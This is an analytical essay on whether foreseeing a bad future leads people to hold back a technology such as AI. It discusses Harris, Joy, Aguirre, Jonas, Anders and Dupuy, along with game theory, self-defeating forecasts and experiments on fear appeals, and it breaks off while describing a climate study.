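# Does foreseeing a bad future lead people to hold back a technology?

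## The claim and the steps it depends on

Technological restraint is a choice not to develop, test or use a feasible technology, or to delay or limit it. Governments, companies and scientists have held back some weapons, chemicals and medical techniques, but have pressed ahead with others that they themselves thought dangerous. Factors such as damage already done, cheap substitutes, cost or rivalry could explain the difference, but some writers think foresight matters most. They argue that people who clearly see a technology taking them towards a future nobody wants will find the will to change course, and will do so together. This argument has become prominent in debates on artificial intelligence (AI), where the worst feared harms have not happened.

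### Harris's argument

The clearest current statement of the claim is *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), the edited text of a TED talk from April of that year. Tristan Harris worked at Google as a design ethicist before he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning organisation that turned from social media to AI in 2023. He distinguishes "the possible", what a technology could do at its best, from "the probable", what the incentives behind it are likely to produce. Social media could have connected people, but because companies earned their money from attention, addiction and division were always more likely. For AI he sees two probable outcomes. If everyone gets the most powerful systems, the result is chaos, with fraud, hacking and misuse of biology. If a few companies or states keep the systems to themselves, they gain unprecedented power. Harris wants a narrow path between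 the two, on which responsibility matches power, and he thinks developers are missing it because each reasons that someone else will build the technology anyway.

He moves from this diagnosis to restraint in a few sentences. He argues that once everyone knows that everyone knows the path is insane, the rational choice is to coordinate on finding another, even if nobody yet knows what it is. He sums this up as "Clarity generates agency." He asks for a worldwide consensus that the present course is unacceptable, and for a commitment to deploy AI with wisdom and foresight. He cites the treaties on nuclear testing and the ozone layer, and the check on heritable gene editing, as earlier cases where clarity had this effect, but grants that AI is much harder than any of them.

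Much of Harris's talk depends on the difference between calling a future inevitable and calling it difficult to avoid. People who think it is inevitable stop looking for alternatives, and the belief becomes self-fulfilling if enough people stop, whereas people who think it is difficult to avoid can admit every obstacle and keep looking. Harris supports the distinction with a thought experiment: if no one on Earth wanted AI to arrive in this way, the laws of physics would not force it into society. That is correct, and it refutes the idea that technologies arrive without anyone choosing them. But it doesn't address the harder case in which several parties each choose a course for good reasons of their own and together produce a result that all of them dislike. It is also not obvious that nobody wants the present course, since some of the people building AI say they want it.

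### Five steps

Harris's argument depends on at least these five steps, although he does not set it out this way. Any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

1. People foresee the harm and believe in it. This is false if those with the power to act hear the warning in time and disbelieve it, or accept the prediction and do not think the outcome bad.
2. The belief produces a will to act. This is false if people who accept the warning go on doing, buying and voting for the same things as before.
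3. The belief becomes common knowledge, so that each party knows that the others share it. This is false if most people are alarmed in private and take everyone else to be unconcerned.
4. Shared belief makes holding back each party's best choice. This is false if a party that believes the warning, and knows that its rivals believe it, still does better by going ahead.
5. The parties keep the agreement. This is false if signatories cheat, or if outsiders build the technology, and nobody can detect or stop them.

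The claim depends on every step, so it is less likely to hold than any single one. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole claim would have about a 33% chance.

Harris's own testimony is mixed on whether believing in the danger gives people the will to act. Interviewed on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that people who hear the full list of AI risks feel overwhelmed "and then they shut down", and that talking about the danger had not yet changed the course by much. His remedy is for people to see the whole problem more clearly and then ask what they want to steer towards. He may be right, but the remedy makes the claim hard to test. If every failure to act is taken as a sign that people have not seen the problem clearly enough, no failure can count as evidence against the idea that seeing clearly leads to action.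 The claim can be tested only if someone can measure belief separately from action, for instance through surveys or private records, and then check whether action follows.

His earlier campaign raises a different doubt. Harris told The Great Simplification that he saw the effects of the attention economy coming in 2013, and that most people understood them only around 2020. By March 2026 he counted 35 American states with some form of phone-free school policy, and more than a dozen countries that had moved to keep younger children off social media. These rules came years after his warning, when a generation of children had already grown up with the products. Visible harm, meaning past damage or a near miss, explains that timing at least as well as foresight does.

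Even when every step seems to hold, foreseeing the danger may not be the main reason for the restraint. A government may warn of a danger, then sign a treaty and comply with it mainly because it has a cheap substitute or no use for the technology.

### Foresight, restraint and their neighbours

Foresight is a reasoned belief about a harm that has not yet happened, held early enough to act on. A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is. A scenario is a detailed story of how a future could unfold, with or without a probability. "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a Wired essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), contains all three. Joy repeats a scenario from the engineer Eric Drexler, in which tiny self-copying machines spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. He reports a forecast by the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human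 extinction at 30 per cent or more. He also argues for his own belief that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could let people cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without rare materials such as plutonium.

A reasoned belief can still be wrong. Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, the machines behind Drexler's story, was quite likely to come within 20 years, but it didn't. Warnings that come early enough to act on usually have less evidence behind them than later ones, so a sceptic has reasonable grounds for waiting.

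Collective restraint means that several parties choose not to develop, test or use a technology they could have, or choose to delay or limit it. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, defines it more narrowly as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it, and treats delay as a separate strategy. The wider definition fits the argument about AI better, because many people who call for restraint on AI want a moratorium, an agreed halt that is temporary or open to review.

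Restraint is easy to confuse with defense, adaptation and regulation after harm. People can defend themselves against a technology while its development continues. Joy considered such "shields" and rejected them, partly because the artificial immune system that Drexler had proposed for the biosphere might attack the biosphere itself. People can also adapt by changing their institutions so that the technology does less damage. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) argues mainly for restraint, but he also suggests a form of adaptation, a universal basic income or a grant of basic assets for workers whom AI displaces. Regulation after harm, like the rules on phones in schools, follows an injury and requires no foresight.

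Finally, developers abandon many projects because they do not work or cost too much. These cases are the hardest to distinguish from restraint because the motives can be mixed. Maas lists nuclear-powered aircraft among the abandoned technologies, giving both risk and cost as reasons, and warns that the exact reason in such cases can be hard to determine. An abandoned technology supports Harris's claim only if its developers could have made it work at a price they were willing to pay, and stopped because of a harm they foresaw.

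### Common knowledge and two kinds of game

Common knowledge exists when everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on. Harris gives an example from family life in the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, a March 2026 podcast episode about a documentary film. Someone who worries about AI talks to relatives who mention only how useful it is for writing software, and comes away feeling alone. The relatives may be worried too. If they have all watched the same film, and all know that the others have, they can stop guessing about one another. In the same episode, Daniel Kwan, one of the film's producers, sees an obstacle in how much AI affects. He says nuclear war has one basic worst case to show on screen, whereas one could make a million films about AI. An audience could leave such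 a film knowing that everyone is worried, even though each person is worried about something different.

Whether common knowledge leads to restraint depends on what each party stands to gain. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Two companies that both fear an AI disaster are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would win the market by going ahead when the other stops, and would fall behind by stopping when the other goes ahead. Fauchet (2026) writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind, and that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them".

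In a coordination game, each party's best choice is to do what the others do. A company or state in this position would prefer that everyone hold back, and will hold back if it expects the others to, but it will race if it expects them to race. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, considers restraint rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could give this confidence to governments that distrust each other.

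Harris's inference can work in a coordination game but fails in a prisoner's dilemma. In the textbook dilemma, the players already have common knowledge of the whole situation, including that a race is worse for both than mutual restraint, and they still race. More clarity about the bad outcome gives them no new reason to stop; they would need a contract, a penalty or different payoffs. In a coordination game, the players may lack only the knowledge of what the others believe. Even then, agreeing that one course is bad does not settle which course should replace it. Harris describes this difficulty, without naming it, when he contrasts chaos with concentrated power. A government that fears chaos will want to lock AI down, which will bring about the concentration of power that others most want to prevent.

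### Joy on relinquishment, Aguirre on closing the gates

Joy made a version of the argument in Wired a quarter of a century before Harris. He called for relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wrote that if people could agree, as a species, on what they wanted and where they were headed, they might understand what they should give up. He feared that without such agreement an arms race would begin and be very hard to end.

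Joy was less confident than Harris that knowledge leads to action. Many people who knew about the dangers seemed to him strangely silent, as if it were enough for universities to employ experts to study them. He replied that "knowing is not a rationale for not acting". He also paid more attention to whether parties would keep an agreement. Parties have more difficulty verifying each other's compliance when forbidden work looks more like legitimate work. Inspectors of nuclear tests could measure radioactivity, but inspectors of commercial genetics or robotics would need unprecedented access to company laboratories and computer networks, new protection for trade secrets, and scientists willing to report their employers. Joy thought the problem difficult but soluble. His best precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. That decision was unilateral and without preconditions,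 so it needed neither common knowledge nor a bargain. It shows that a state can give up a weapon on its own, but not that rivals can agree to give one up together.

Aguirre applies the argument to AI that surpasses human beings at nearly all intellectual tasks. He writes that such AI is "in no way inevitable", and that a widespread understanding that the end of the human era may be near could supply the political will to stop it. He is much more specific than Harris about the alternative. He wants to cap the total computation that goes into a neural network and limit how fast the finished system runs. When he wrote, training a leading model took about 10^25 arithmetical operations. He argues that a cap is enforceable because the hardware is scarce, with one firm making the machines that etch the most advanced chips and one firm making most of the chips. Under his plan, the United States would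 first ask companies to pause above the limit, then require chips in large clusters to report their use and regularly receive permission to keep running. A treaty with China and other chip-making countries would follow, and a United Nations agency could eventually refuse permission outright. He admits that better algorithms might let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so the limit would have to fall or be replaced by rules based on capability and risk.

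Aguirre also gives a reason, missing from Harris's talk, why foresight might change the incentives to race. In his view, companies and governments pursue superhuman AI because they equate intelligence with power and each expects to hold that power. He thinks nobody could control such a system, so it would absorb its builders' power. A party that came to believe this would see nothing to gain from winning the race, and it could hold back without feeling that it had handed victory to a rival. The party would have to believe that even the winner would lose power. A general fear of AI would not be enough, and a government that feared only its rival's AI would have a reason to go faster.

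In a later, longer version of the essay, Aguirre expects this understanding will most likely spread through intense advocacy, which he hopes for, or through "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster". Restraint after a disaster would be a response to visible harm, so it would be no evidence that foresight can lead people to hold back a technology.

### The opposing view: competition decides

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, deny that choosing to hold back a technology matters much in the long run. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than to a ship's captain. Inventors, they argue, find technologies as soon as the prerequisites exist, and often several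 find the same one at once, so if one group holds back, another will soon develop the technology. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents.

Their reply to the usual counterexamples is the strongest part of the case. Societies could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams did the same job for nearly the same price. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Human cloning may not be a real exception, because it would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it became feasible only about a generation ago. They conclude that attempts to block a technology "will fail" if it quickly gives its adopters an overwhelming lead in wealth or arms. If they are right, such a technology would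 arrive even if everyone foresaw the harm, believed in it and knew that the others believed in it.

Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it shows only that a discovery rarely depends on one person when many are searching. It doesn't show what happens when the searchers or their governments agree to stop. On the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that the essay assumes humanity cannot get better at acting as a single agent. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) also rejects total determinism, and argues that people can influence which technologies come first even if they cannot stop the whole advance. A more cautious form of the competition view does not depend on determinism. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview of September 2026, Connor Martin holds only that the industry's competing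 incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, however sudden and widespread the alarm.

Barnett and colleagues can explain any technology that people gave up as one whose advantages were not quick or overwhelming enough, just as Harris can explain any failure to act as a lack of clarity. To test their view, someone has to judge how large the advantage looked at the time of the decision, before the outcome was known. They narrow the dispute by conceding that delaying a technology or regulating its use "may be possible", even if forgoing it entirely is not. A long enough delay might be enough for anyone who wants AI companies to wait until researchers know how to control superhuman systems.

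## Why true warnings are disbelieved and heeded warnings look false

Harris's argument begins with people who foresee a harm and believe it will happen. People struggle to believe in a harm when nothing like it has happened before, and three philosophers wrote about this difficulty. Hans Jonas and Günther Anders, fellow students at Marburg who both left Germany in 1933, wrote about technology after Auschwitz and Hiroshima. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher of a later generation, built on both. All three wanted warnings to work, which gives their doubts about warnings some weight.

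### Jonas on fear as a guide

Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that people's power to act had outgrown their power to foresee. The effects of technology accumulate and create situations for which past experience offers no lessons. Jonas thought ignorance of the final effects was itself "a reason for responsible restraint". He did not yet expect much from fear. It could restrain people when a danger was close enough to hit those causing it, but it failed with distant dangers, "which here matter the most", because their beginnings look innocent. He expected little more from elected governments, because "the non-existent has no lobby" and governments answer to present interests.

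Jonas gave fear a larger role in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He called his method a "heuristics of fear", where a heuristic is an aid to discovery. He argued that people find out what they value by imagining its loss. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) quotes his reason: "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want". Jonas mentions Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a book that can help with this. A reader who recoils from its drugged and contented citizens learns that she cares about more than contentment, whether or not such a society is likely.

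Fear for future generations does not arise by itself, because nobody alive today will share the fate of people born in two centuries. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, contrasts it with the fear of violent death that Thomas Hobbes described, which overcomes people as soon as they see the threat. Jonas therefore set two duties, first to work out a technology's distant effects by reason and imagination, and then to train oneself to be moved by them. This requires a moral education, so a warning that depends on it will not move most people in time.

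Jonas also proposed a rule that the bad prognosis should have priority over the good one, because everything is at stake and predictions are too poor to exclude the worst. The rule rests on an axiom that nobody may gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". So although a person may risk her own savings on a good chance of a fortune, one generation may not risk all the generations after it. People can follow the rule without being convinced that disaster is coming, because it concerns which forecast to act on, not which is more probable. But it gives no answer when every course has its own bad prognosis, as in Harris's choice between chaos and concentrated power.

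Hans Jonas expected people to mock successful warnings. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote, and he thought it the height of injustice to deride the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. They might deserve credit for having been wrong, since their warning may have helped prevent the harm.

### Anders on building more than we can imagine

Anders thought the trouble lay in the imagination. Schraube describes his idea of a "Promethean discrepancy", in which people's capacity to make things has grown enormously while their capacity to picture and feel what those things do has stayed small. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people, far more than anyone could mourn one by one. Anders's *Theses for the Atomic Age* (1960), which began as a discussion paper for students at his 1959 Berlin seminar on the era's moral problems, calls his contemporaries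 "inverted Utopians". Ordinary utopians cannot build the world they imagine, whereas modern people cannot imagine the world they are building. The blog post *Fear of AI is nothing new* applies the passage to the public's difficulty in picturing what AI will do.

Even Anders could not respond at once after seeing the damage. According to Aphelis, he recalled in 1982 that the bombing of Hiroshima had left him in a stupor, and that several years passed before he could write about it. He concluded that feeling calm does not mean people are safe, and that they must deliberately produce the right amount of fear. "Have the courage to be afraid", he wrote in a passage quoted in The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024), and he told readers to frighten their neighbours too. Anders did no experiments to test whether frightened people act or stop listening.

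Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* retells Günther Anders's parable of Noah, who is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning a child or a wife may wear, and walks into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He answers that many have died, and that they are the dead. When they ask when it happened, he says, "Tomorrow." He has come to mourn them today because the day after tomorrow nobody will be left to do it. Then he goes home, washes off the ashes and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false". A roofer who has seen rain over the mountains also comes to help.

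Noah gives the crowd no new information about the flood, but he talks about it as though it had already happened, and two people now believe him enough to work against his prediction. Acting on his warning is easier than holding back a technology, though. An ark protects its passengers without stopping the flood, so building one is defense rather than restraint. A carpenter can usefully start on it alone, whereas a company that stops developing a dangerous technology may change nothing unless others stop too.

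### Dupuy on knowing without believing

At a conference at Stanford in 2005, Dupuy argued that even when people know that a catastrophe is about to happen, "we do not believe what we know". He was criticizing the precautionary principle, which many scholars trace to Jonas. Under the French version of 1995, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay proportionate measures against grave and irreversible damage. Anyone who relies on the principle assumes that uncertainty stops people from acting, and so will ask for more research. Dupuy thought that uncertainty was at most an excuse, and that governments had waited for catastrophes to occur as if only the event could justify having foreseen it.

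His best evidence comes from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who remembered that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When it came, he was struck by how easily it became part of the real world. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with uncertainty*, add two disasters. According to a study of floods in India, damage rose because people were indifferent to timely warnings. According to a study of the Ruiz volcano in Colombia, its mudflows surprised many people despite accurate risk assessments and intensive public education. Dupuy and Grinbaum concede that people sometimes see a catastrophe coming and adjust to it.

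The two disasters are weak evidence for the thesis, because they show that people failed to act, not that they disbelieved the warnings. A farmer may believe a flood warning and stay to guard his cattle, or have nowhere else to go. Bergson did report a state of mind, but he was one man recalling it later. To show that disbelief was the obstacle, someone would have to ask people before a disaster what they expected, then compare their answers with what they did.

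Dupuy also cites the English researcher David Fleming, who suggested that a community recognises a risk only to the extent that it believes solutions exist. Fleming called this the "inverse principle of risk evaluation". Harris wants people to agree that the present path is unacceptable before anyone knows of a better one, but if Fleming was right, many of them will deny the danger until they believe a solution exists.

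### Treating the catastrophe as fixed

Dupuy traces the disbelief to the way people picture time. They normally think of the future as a tree whose branches depend on what they do now. A catastrophe lies on only some branches, and no branch is real yet, so people can always suppose that they are on a safe one. In support, Dupuy and Grinbaum cite the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who concluded that people are reluctant to think through the branches of a decision one at a time because each requires them to assume something that may be false. That suggests people reason badly about several possible futures, but it does not show that they would act better if they pictured only one.

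Dupuy proposes this under the name "projected time", in which people treat the future as fixed and imagine looking back at the present from after the event. He takes his model from French economic planning after the Second World War. Planners consulted widely to form an image of the future that was attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to act on. Because firms and officials acted on it, the announced future came about. People could treat the plan as settled although they all knew that it depended on them.

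The method faces an obvious objection when nobody wants the predicted future. If announcing a catastrophe leads people to prevent it, the catastrophe was never fixed, but if it is fixed, they can't prevent it and have no reason to help Noah with his ark. Dupuy sees this contradiction and illustrates it with the prophet Jonah. *Diabolical Diagramming* (Shores, 2022) reports Dupuy's reading that Jonah fled from God's command because he expected Nineveh to repent and be spared, which would make him a false prophet.

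Dupuy replies that people need an image of the future terrible enough to repel them and credible enough to trigger the actions that would prevent it, and he adds the qualification "barring an accident". This qualification keeps the catastrophe in the fixed future with a very small weight, ε. Deterrence then works with a weight of 1 − ε, and it works because it could fail. If ε were zero, the future would contain nothing to frighten people, and they would relax. Dupuy and Grinbaum give the example of Sir John Stevens, London's police commissioner, who said in 2004 that some terrorist attack would inevitably get through and that his job was to make sure it did not.

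Stevens's remark makes good sense because London faced many possible attacks, so he could expect one to succeed and still try to stop each of them. This does not help Dupuy much, since a catastrophe that can happen only once offers no such series. Dupuy's main example, nuclear war, raises a different difficulty because the world has already come close to it. Dupuy recalls in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020) that this happened dozens of times. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for much of the 1960s, credited luck for the world's survival. Dupuy suggests that the near misses protected people by keeping them from growing complacent. He may be right, but a near miss has already happened, so leaders who grew careful after one were responding to visible harm.

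It is also unclear what Dupuy's metaphysics adds to the ordinary claim that a catastrophe is possible and will stay unlikely only while people keep fearing it. Dupuy insists that his claim is different, because projected time has no branches and ε is not a probability in the usual sense. But by Shores's account, he asks only that a theory of time be consistent and useful, not that it be true. The usefulness of his theory then depends on whether people who treat a disaster as fate do more to prevent it than people who treat it as a serious possibility, and he offers no test of that.

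Warnings of certain catastrophe may also fail to make people act. Dupuy himself attacks the French "collapsologists" because he thinks their announcements demobilise people. One of them, Yves Cochet, wrote that the collapse of globalised society was certain by about 2030. Dupuy also rejects as absurd a view wrongly attributed to him, that holding a catastrophe to be certain gives the best chance of avoiding it. He distinguishes what is certain from what is necessary, but few people who hear a warning will do the same. Shores adds that the method requires a whole society to coordinate on the same feared future. Those who profit from fossil fuels could believe the warning and still carry on, because they may expect to shelter from the consequences.

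### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Social scientists had noticed Dupuy's problem before he did. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1936 that a public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes. Marx's prediction that workers would grow more miserable encouraged them to organise, which slowed the process he had predicted. A prediction that fails because people act on it is called a self-defeating prophecy. In 1948 Merton described the reverse, the self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a rumour that a sound bank is failing, which makes the bank fail because its depositors believe it and all withdraw their money.

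Forecasters can avoid the problem by stating a condition. The French traffic service Bison Futé tells drivers how crowded the roads will be if nobody changes plans, so its forecast isn't wrong if many of them then stay at home. Unconditional forecasts are harder, but in 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that they can still come true if the forecaster knows how people will react and the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, within fixed limits. The forecaster has to find a fixed point, which is a forecast that matches the outcome after people have reacted to it.

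Suppose a technology carries a 0.8 risk of disaster if people expect no danger, but they take more care when the published forecast is higher, so that the true risk is 0.8 minus 0.6 times the forecast. A forecaster who publishes 0.8 frightens people into cutting the risk to 0.32 and looks like an alarmist, whereas one who publishes 0.2 reassures them, and the risk falls only to 0.68. The only forecast *f* that matches the resulting risk is 0.5, the solution to *f* = 0.8 − 0.6*f*.

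Suppose that people ignore any forecast that puts the risk below 0.6, but respond to a forecast of 0.6 or more with measures that cut the risk from 0.8 to 0.2. A forecast below 0.6 will be too low, because the risk stays at 0.8, and a higher one will be too high, because the risk falls to 0.2. No forecast can be accurate, even if the forecaster knows exactly how people will respond.

| Published forecast | True risk if people react gradually | True risk if people react only at 0.6 or more |
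|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When people react gradually, an accurate forecast of 0.5 leaves an even chance of disaster, whereas falsely announcing that disaster is certain lowers the risk to 0.2. A campaigner who cares only about the outcome therefore has a reason to exaggerate. But once the public notices and starts to discount what it hears, the 0.6 in the formula shrinks, and every later warning lowers the risk by less.

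The example also shows roughly how strongly people would have to react for Dupuy's solution to work. For a forecast of 0.01 to come true in the gradual case, the strength of their reaction would have to be 79 instead of 0.6, or about 130 times as great. Dupuy would reject this translation into probabilities, since his ε is not an ordinary probability. But a society would still have to be extraordinarily alert to keep a large danger small merely by fearing the small part that remained.

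### What a heeded warning leaves behind

A warning that people heeded and a warning about nothing both end without a disaster. Dupuy observes that the doomsayer therefore gets no credit whatever happens. If the disaster comes, nobody is grateful, and some may blame the prophet for it. If it does not come, the event goes on seeming impossible and the effort to prevent it looks wasted. Anyone who judges forecasters by how often they were right will give the most credit to those whom everybody ignored. *AI 2027*, a scenario whose authors hope it will not come true, will be hard to score for the same reason.

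Anyone who raised a false alarm can claim to have prevented the disaster. Jonas wrote only that having been wrong *may* be the alarmists' merit. To show that a warning worked, a historian has to establish that people changed course because of it and that the danger would have been real if they had not. Evidence can come from places that ignored the warning or from damage that had already begun. Joy's warning did not prevent the molecular assemblers he forecast, because governments and companies kept funding nanotechnology.

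Belief can also bring a technology about. Suppose that a technology has a 0.9 chance of arriving if most people expect it, because investors pay for it and opponents give up, and a 0.3 chance if most people doubt it. A forecast of either 0.9 or 0.3 will then be accurate if the public believes it. Harris had this kind of loop in mind when he warned against calling a future inevitable. People who call a technology inevitable may still be right, since Barnett and colleagues think competition would produce it whatever anyone believed. The technology's arrival would not show whether belief or competition had caused it.

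Dupuy quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that anyone who is certain war is coming helps to bring it about, and that anyone who is certain of peace grows careless and drifts into war. In his view, only a person who sees the danger and never forgets it can act sensibly. This advice is close to Harris's distinction between what is inevitable and what is only difficult to avoid. It also fits the ordinary picture of branching time better than the idea of catastrophe as fate.

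### The objection to governing by fear

If most people cannot believe a distant warning, a government that does believe it may be tempted to act without their consent. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas asked what kind of state could impose the frugality needed to avoid ecological disaster, and saw a possible need for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". According to the Claremont Review of Books, he found three advantages in Marxist government in theory: a planned economy, total power and an ascetic morality. In practice, he thought, Marxist regimes worshipped technology and pursued economic gain like everyone else. He also wondered whether rulers might have to use what Plato called a noble lie, a deception for the public good, which would give the state the same temptation to exaggerate that campaigners have.

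Dinneen, who defends Jonas, reports the main criticisms. Kerry Whiteside argues that authoritarian rule follows from Jonas's own premises, because most people find the science hard to understand and are unwilling to limit themselves. He adds that Jonas compared real democracies with an idealised communism. Marianna Gensabella Furnari finds the noble lie self-contradictory because it coerces people into a responsibility they ought to take on freely. Lars Svendsen, whose doubts Franzini Tibaldeo mentions, asks how large a part fear should play in people's lives.

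Dinneen and Franzini Tibaldeo both answer that the passages on tyranny are themselves warnings. On their reading, Jonas wants people to accept limits while they can still choose them, so he describes the dictatorship that an ecological collapse would make necessary. His hope that "the grim truth can also inspire" the many as well as the few gives this reading some support. But he also wrote that the solution must come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which does not rule out compulsion.

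Restraint under such a regime would not support Harris's claim, since it would show only what a ruler can impose on people the warning had failed to convince. The restraint also might not last, because a government caught lying about one danger would have trouble getting anyone to believe it about the next.

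## How pictures of a bad future change opinions

In Anders's parable, two people hear Noah mourn the future dead and then help him build an ark. Researchers can check whether real people respond this way by showing a frightening message to some people and not to others, then comparing what the two groups believe, support and do. These experiments test the second step of Harris's argument, that believing in a danger produces a will to act. Psychologists have run them on health and safety since the 1950s, and more recently on climate change and AI.

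### Witte's theory of fear messages

The extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992, is among the most widely applied theories of frightening messages, according to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories about heavy drinking. In Witte's account, someone who hears a warning first judges how severe the harm is and how likely it is to reach her. If the threat seems small, she ignores the message. If it frightens her, she then judges whether the recommended action would work and whether she could carry it out, which Witte calls efficacy. If she believes both, she controls the danger by taking that action. If she doubts either, she controls her fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or turning against whoever warned her. For example, a smoker who is sure that he cannot quit may decide that the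 statistics on lung cancer are exaggerated.

Witte's theory would explain why Harris's listeners shut down, since they may see nothing they can do about the risks. But it counts against Harris's remedy of greater clarity, because seeing a threat more clearly makes helpless people more afraid without convincing them that they can do anything about it. Convincing them is also harder when the danger is shared. A smoker can protect himself by quitting, but a voter who wants a treaty on AI has to believe that a treaty would work, that governments could agree on one and that her own vote would help.

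### What experiments on fear have found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study compared people who saw a message designed to frighten them with people who saw a milder message or none. On average, the frightening messages had a small effect, moving attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the frightening message has about a 58% chance of scoring higher than a random person who did not.

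Messages that told people the recommended action would work, or that they could do it, had about twice the effect of messages that did not (0.43 against 0.21). Messages that asked for a single action, such as a vaccination, had a larger effect than those that asked for a lasting habit, such as exercise, by the same margin. Messages that stressed both how bad the harm was and how likely it was to affect the reader had an effect of 0.39, compared with 0.12 for those that stressed neither. Audiences with more women responded somewhat more strongly. Raising the fear in a message from moderate to high made no difference, although that comparison was based on only 21 samples.

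These results support a weak version of Witte's theory, in which efficacy makes fear messages work better. They contradict a strong version, in which frightening messages without efficacy backfire, because even those messages had a small positive effect. But Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained a statement about efficacy, not whether its readers felt able to act. Most smokers already know that quitting would help them, even when a message doesn't say so. Someone who reads for the first time that AI might end human life has no such knowledge, so a frightening message without efficacy could still backfire with that reader.

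*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports the view of Gerjo Kok and colleagues that fear appeals are effective only in very rare cases. Some messages do backfire, even if the average message does not. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Attitudes also change more easily than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies had measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

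Fear may not push people towards any particular action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, who observed that fear alone does not predict whether people will sell their shares, listen to the weather report or start running.

Most of this evidence concerns people protecting their own health. Of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, 202 dealt with health and only 13 with the environment or society. The effect in those 13 was similar, at 0.24, but its confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45. Supporting a collective limit differs from protecting oneself because it requires almost nothing of an individual, who benefits only if others accept the limit too. A 1965 experiment in the collection compared threats to the listener, to his family and to the nation. The threat to the family moved attitudes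 strongly in the intended direction, the threat to the nation had no effect, and the threat to the listener moved them the opposite way. Each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, so the pattern could be due to chance.

*Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* cites a study in which people with more fearful personalities were more willing to accept restrictions on everyone during the pandemic. This is some evidence about support for shared limits, but it is a correlation with temperament, not the effect of a warning, and people could already see the harm around them.

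### The climate experiment in 63 countries

Climate change is closer to the case of AI, because no one can escape it by acting alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. They randomly assigned each participant to one exercise or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

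Three of the exercises had participants picture a bad future in different ways. The first was meant to provoke negative emotion. Participants read that people who worried about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The second was meant to reduce psychological distance, the sense that climate change will happen later and to somebody else. Participants read about recent disasters in their own region, then wrote about what climate change would do to them, their families and their communities. In the third, participants thought of a child under five and wrote a letter for that child to read in about 2055, describing what they had done, and still wanted to do, to leave a habitable planet.

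The researchers measured four things. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated four statements about the reality and danger of climate change and nine policies, such as carbon taxes and public transport. They said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. They could also do up to eight pages of a dull task, searching through 60 numbers a page for those with an even first digit and an odd second one. For every page a participant finished, the researchers paid for a tree.

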